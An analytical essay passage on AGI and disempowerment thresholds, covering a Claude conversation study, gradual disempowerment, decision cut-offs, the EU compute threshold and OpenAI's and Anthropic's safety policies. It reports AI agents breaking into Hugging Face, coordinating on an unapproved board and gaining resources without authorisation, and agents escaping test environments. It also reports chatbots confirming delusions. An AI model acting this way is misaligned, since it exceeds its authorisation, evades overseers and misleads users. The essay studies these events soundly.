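One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for disempowerment potential. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user's regret. To protect privacy, software then grouped similar cases and summarised them.

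| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

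The most common severe problem appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

These rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. The study covers only Claude and treats each conversation separately, so it would miss somebody who acted on bad advice and never came back to complain.

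Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common. They can't say why. The chatbot may have changed, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

### When the two senses come apart

Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment, a societal threat, could occur with or without much individual disempowerment. A low rate in their study is therefore not evidence against it.

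A society can lose its power without any of its members being situationally disempowered. This could happen in a country where everybody is well informed, knows what she values and votes accordingly, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour and ignores election results. The reverse is also possible. Millions of people could let a chatbot write their love letters and regret it, and so lose something as individuals, in a society that keeps its power because human officials run the government and voters regularly remove them from office.

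The two may still be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams tend to adopt the AI's judgements, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that nobody holds.

### A government that never says no

Suppose a government receives AI advice on 1,000 decisions a year. It can legally reject any of the advice, but it has accepted all of it for ten years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) would class this as disempowerment if voting rights and formal authority survived while actual power had moved elsewhere. The record of acceptance doesn't show whether power has moved.

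A patient who has taken her doctor's advice for ten years still controls her treatment if she would refuse something absurd. The British monarch can legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and hardly anybody thinks the monarch controls what becomes law. Whether the government is more like the patient or the monarch depends on what it would do with bad advice.

Somebody could test whether officials really check recommendations by planting a few bad ones among the real ones. If officials had an even chance of catching each bad one, they would miss ten in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so ten misses would be strong evidence that nobody is really checking. More approval steps may not help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without scrutiny, and warns that overseers who get too many requests may start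 approving them by habit.

Officials might also catch every planted error and still be unable to govern without the system, because only the system can write the budget. Whether that is disempowerment depends on which powers matter. A government that can veto a plan but can't produce one has kept some control over its future and lost some, and measurement can't determine how important the lost control was.

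### People who hand over decisions and are content

Suppose most people in a country let AI choose their jobs, partners and politicians, and say they have never been happier. Carlsmith fears disempowerment that is imposed on people, so this case wouldn't count if they chose it freely. Kulveit and colleagues could still count it, since these people may no longer influence anything.

Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself. A woman who has thought it over and doesn't want to make her own decisions acts on her values when she delegates them. Yet their rating scheme would flag her as a severe case of action distortion potential, because she hands over decisions in many areas of life. The published rates may therefore include some people who have lost nothing they wanted to keep.

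But contentment is poor evidence of *informed* consent. In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages the AI had written for them and said things like "it wasn't me".

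Consent also has to be fairly free, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture passes through AI, people who avoid it will find it harder to take part. If the arrangement is permanent, it also binds people who never agreed to it, such as the grandchildren of adults who knowingly gave up control in 2040. Someone who thinks each generation is entitled to choose for itself will call this disempowerment even if the grandchildren are happy.

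### Control lost for a few days

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is a borderline case of "loss of control". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the incident with a list of warning signs for loss of control and finds a clear case of one, gaining resources without authorisation.

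OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents, in the same sense that a driver who skids on ice and recovers three seconds later loses control of the car. But humanity didn't lose its ability to steer its future, just as the driver didn't lose the ability to drive. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a loss that people can reverse isn't permanent disempowerment.

The phrase can also describe an ongoing condition. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents built on current systems won't escape their testing environments. If so, their control was incomplete before July and still is, whether or not anything else goes wrong. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". That description seems sensible, because a warning shot is evidence of a danger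 and doesn't have to be an instance of it.

### Did people have control before?

How much power people can lose depends on how much they have. In an electorate of 50 million, one person's vote almost never changes the result, so an individual voter who loses all influence over the government loses very little, though the electorate as a whole may lose a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they admit that many of these institutions have no external reference point for measuring this.

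The baseline also depends on whether power is relative. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 12 percent, workers as a group would earn twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change "relative disempowerment" and consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. They reserve "absolute disempowerment" for cases such as people struggling to meet basic needs.

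They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. That is a good reason to think relative power matters. But someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and free time could know the same facts and call the tenfold growth a success. "Disempowerment", like "catastrophe", is a thick concept, so people who apply it here are also judging that influence is worth having for more than the benefits it brings.

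### Could anything count against the thesis?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse the trend, as they have with earlier technologies.

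This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance but argue that much of it could backfire. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, people come to depend on the state. If the state protects culture from AI, it gains power over what people think. They also say that prosperity could hide the loss of power. A harsher critic could therefore object that the thesis fits any outcome, since poverty, wealth, action and inaction could all be signs of disempowerment.

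The thesis claims that institutions serve people less well when they need those people less, which could turn out to be false. If wages and income tax shrank to a small part of the economy but voters could still remove governments and change policy, that would be evidence against the claim. Oil states are some evidence for it, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

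Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these measure how much people use AI, and the researchers ask how to tell helpful use from harmful displacement. AI's share of the economy is especially hard to interpret because AI's earnings currently go to its owners. If those owners are people, falling wages may show that some people are losing power to others, which is a different problem from humanity as a whole losing power.

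Another of their indicators, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, is more relevant. Researchers could check whether policy still changes when public opinion does, and compare the result with the years before AI advice became common. To test reversibility, a ministry could try working without its AI systems for a month each year. If it failed, and did worse each time, that would support the thesis even if every citizen was satisfied. If it coped, its officials could probably still take back the decisions they had handed over.

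## Choosing a threshold in advance

A government can act without knowing where AGI or disempowerment begins, but it has to decide when to act. That decision depends largely on how bad it would be to act too early or too late.

### The cost of being wrong

Suppose that in 2026 a minister is considering a programme to retrain workers before 2030. If she pays for it and AGI doesn't arrive, that is a false alarm, which costs *F*. If she does nothing and AGI arrives, that is a miss, which costs *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing on this scale. If *p* is the probability of AGI by 2030, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. She should act when doing nothing costs more:

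*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.10, as it was for the officials judging the attack on the water supply. The forecaster in the worked example gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.20 with the threshold at 95 and 0.60 with the threshold at 80, and the weighted average is 0.355. All three probabilities are above 0.10, so the minister should act whichever one she uses.

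| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Cut-off | Probability 0.20 | Probability 0.355 | Probability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times | 0.10 | act | act | act |
| Three times | 0.25 | wait | act | act |
| Equal | 0.50 | wait | wait | act |
| Half | 0.67 | wait | wait | wait |

The meaning of "AGI" affects her decision only if the cut-off falls between 0.20 and 0.60, which happens when a miss is between two-thirds as bad and four times as bad as a false alarm. This is worth checking before anyone spends a year on a definition.

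The rule assumes that every miss costs the same, which is unlikely. Suppose the programme costs $1 billion and would save nothing if X is below 80, $1 billion if X is between 80 and 90, $3 billion between 90 and 95, and $9 billion at 95 or above. The expected saving is 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.20 × 9 = $2.5 billion, which is more than the programme costs, so she should pay for it however "AGI" is defined.

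### Rules and standards

A minister who writes a law also has to choose between what lawyers call a rule, such as "no driving over 70 miles an hour", and a standard, such as "no driving at an unreasonable speed". A driver can easily tell whether she is obeying the rule, but it forbids 71 on an empty road and allows 69 in fog. A standard lets a court take conditions into account, but the driver has to guess what the court will consider unreasonable.

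In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that legislators can't avoid such cases, because they can't foresee everything and haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. Until somebody brings a toy car, the town hasn't weighed the peace of the park against the children's fun. A more exact rule would have settled whether toy cars are allowed without anyone considering that choice.

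Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is worked out. Legislators work out a rule before anybody acts, whereas much of a standard is worked out later, case by case, by courts and the people it governs. Suppose a rule costs $100 to write and $1 to apply each time, and a standard costs $20 to write and $5 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 20 cases. Drivers make millions of journeys, so speed limits are worth working out in detail, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, which is an argument for using standards there.

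In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), Timothy Endicott argues that vagueness in a law is not always a defect. A law against neglecting a child would be worse if it listed how many minutes a parent may leave the room. This seems right when an independent court applies the law. It is less reassuring when an AI company writes its own standard and then judges whether it has met that standard, because the company has the same freedom that Ines and Paul had in 2031.

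### Five designs

The table shows five ways to decide when an AI system needs a licence, using X from the worked example.

| Design | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One line | A licence from 90 | Treats 89.9 and 90 differently, so a developer can stop just short |
| Graded lines | A report from 80, an outside audit from 90, a licence from 95 | Gives people more lines to argue about, and still runs out at the top |
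| Borderline zone | Nothing below 80, a licence from 95, temporary safeguards and more tests in between | Has two edges of its own, and systems may stay in the zone for years |
| Bundle of indicators | A licence if a system passes two of three tests | The tests may all make the same mistake |
| Expert panel | A licence if the panel finds the system "general" | Developers can't predict the ruling, and the losers may not trust it |

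Graded thresholds make each dispute less important. Suppose a developer's duties cost $90 million in total. If they all start at one threshold, a difference of a tenth of a point can cost the developer $90 million. If they are split equally across three thresholds, the same difference can cost $30 million.

As with Metaculus's four tests, the tests in a bundle should be fairly independent. If each of three tests is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of the time. If the tests always go wrong together, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time.

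A borderline zone suits a vague term best because officials don't have to treat a 92 percent machine as a clear case. It works well when the temporary safeguards impose little burden, but badly when the only useful safeguard is to stop.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed threshold with considerable discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using indicators such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models.

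Counting computation is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. But computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By this formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

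Legislators expected the threshold to go out of date, so the Act lets the Commission change it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the threshold at 10^25 and explained what to count, including computation used to generate synthetic training data. One can see this as learning, since developers had begun to rely on such data. A critic could answer that clarifying the count is easier than admitting that computation is an increasingly poor proxy. If the Commission later raises the threshold, people will argue again about whether it learned that models of that size are harmless or gave in to the companies that make them.

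### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets graded thresholds. The first version, in December 2023, had four levels from "low" to "critical", and allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version kept only "High" and "Critical" because, OpenAI said, the lower levels played no part in its decisions. A model at either remaining level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The newer version is simpler, but it replaced a maximum score with OpenAI's own judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient.

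OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) counts a model as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Many" and "hardened" are vague, so the definition has borderline cases.

In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. In August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of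 a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

Two kinds of software aren't obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI could probably have interpreted the Critical threshold in a way that excluded Astra. It didn't do so, even though the Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

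The framework is less precise about what happens next. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI has other safeguards behind these refusals, but the framework sets no number for deciding whether the safeguards together are sufficient, so the vagueness is now mostly in the word "sufficiently".

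Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the framework itself after Astra came close to the Critical level, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. The attack may have taught OpenAI that a model can do harm before it is released. But OpenAI may also be making room for its next model by rewriting the rules just as one approaches the highest level. In its favour, OpenAI judged Astra by the existing definition.

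Graded scales have also run out of levels. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical as well, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Critical is the highest level, so a more dangerous successor would get the same rating. OpenAI credits the model with helping to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

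### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, it would need stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

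The table lists the main later changes and the reasons Anthropic gave for them, taken from the changelogs in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its July 2026 revision. It also gives a less charitable reading of each change.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Less charitable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaces tests fixed beforehand | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious | Anthropic judges its own argument |
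| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and tricking it is a likelier route to misuse | Anthropic lowered the standard in the month it first applied it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delays depend partly on what competitors do | A careful company that pauses alone may let careless ones set the pace | Anthropic dropped a promise before it became expensive |
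| 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | New wording for the threshold on AI research | The old wording was hard to apply | New wording can postpone the day when a model qualifies |

When Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0, it wrote that capability levels set in advance had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

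In these cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The error-cost rule supports this decision, because the company found those safeguards affordable, so a false alarm would do little harm and the cut-off was low. An unnecessary pause would do far more harm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If the precaution is a pause and a false alarm does 66 units of harm, the cut-off is 66 / (66 + 99) = 0.40. An ambiguous test result matters much more at the higher cut-off.

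Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, though it doesn't promise to.

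Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

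Each side has a point about a different part of the change. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite a threshold or collect better evidence, but only the argument about careless rivals could justify making a pause depend on competitors. That argument may be correct, but it was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made a stronger promise. By the conditions for fair revision set out earlier, Anthropic did well to announce the change before declaring that any model had passed the AI research threshold. Still, people who relied on the old promise got less than they expected.

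The threshold on AI research was especially hard to word. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In July it ruled out cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, because it wanted to detect runaway acceleration. For example, suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year, and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. AI that keeps the rate at 10 has doubled it compared with what it would have been, but doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

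A finding from METR shows why the choice of baseline matters. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in previous years, and that the use of AI in research could explain about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. On these figures, progress on those tasks was twice as fast as in previous years, but only about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would have been without AI.

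On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

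The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept rewording the threshold to avoid reaching it. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because by November reaching the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic therefore had less to lose by declaring that it had reached the threshold.
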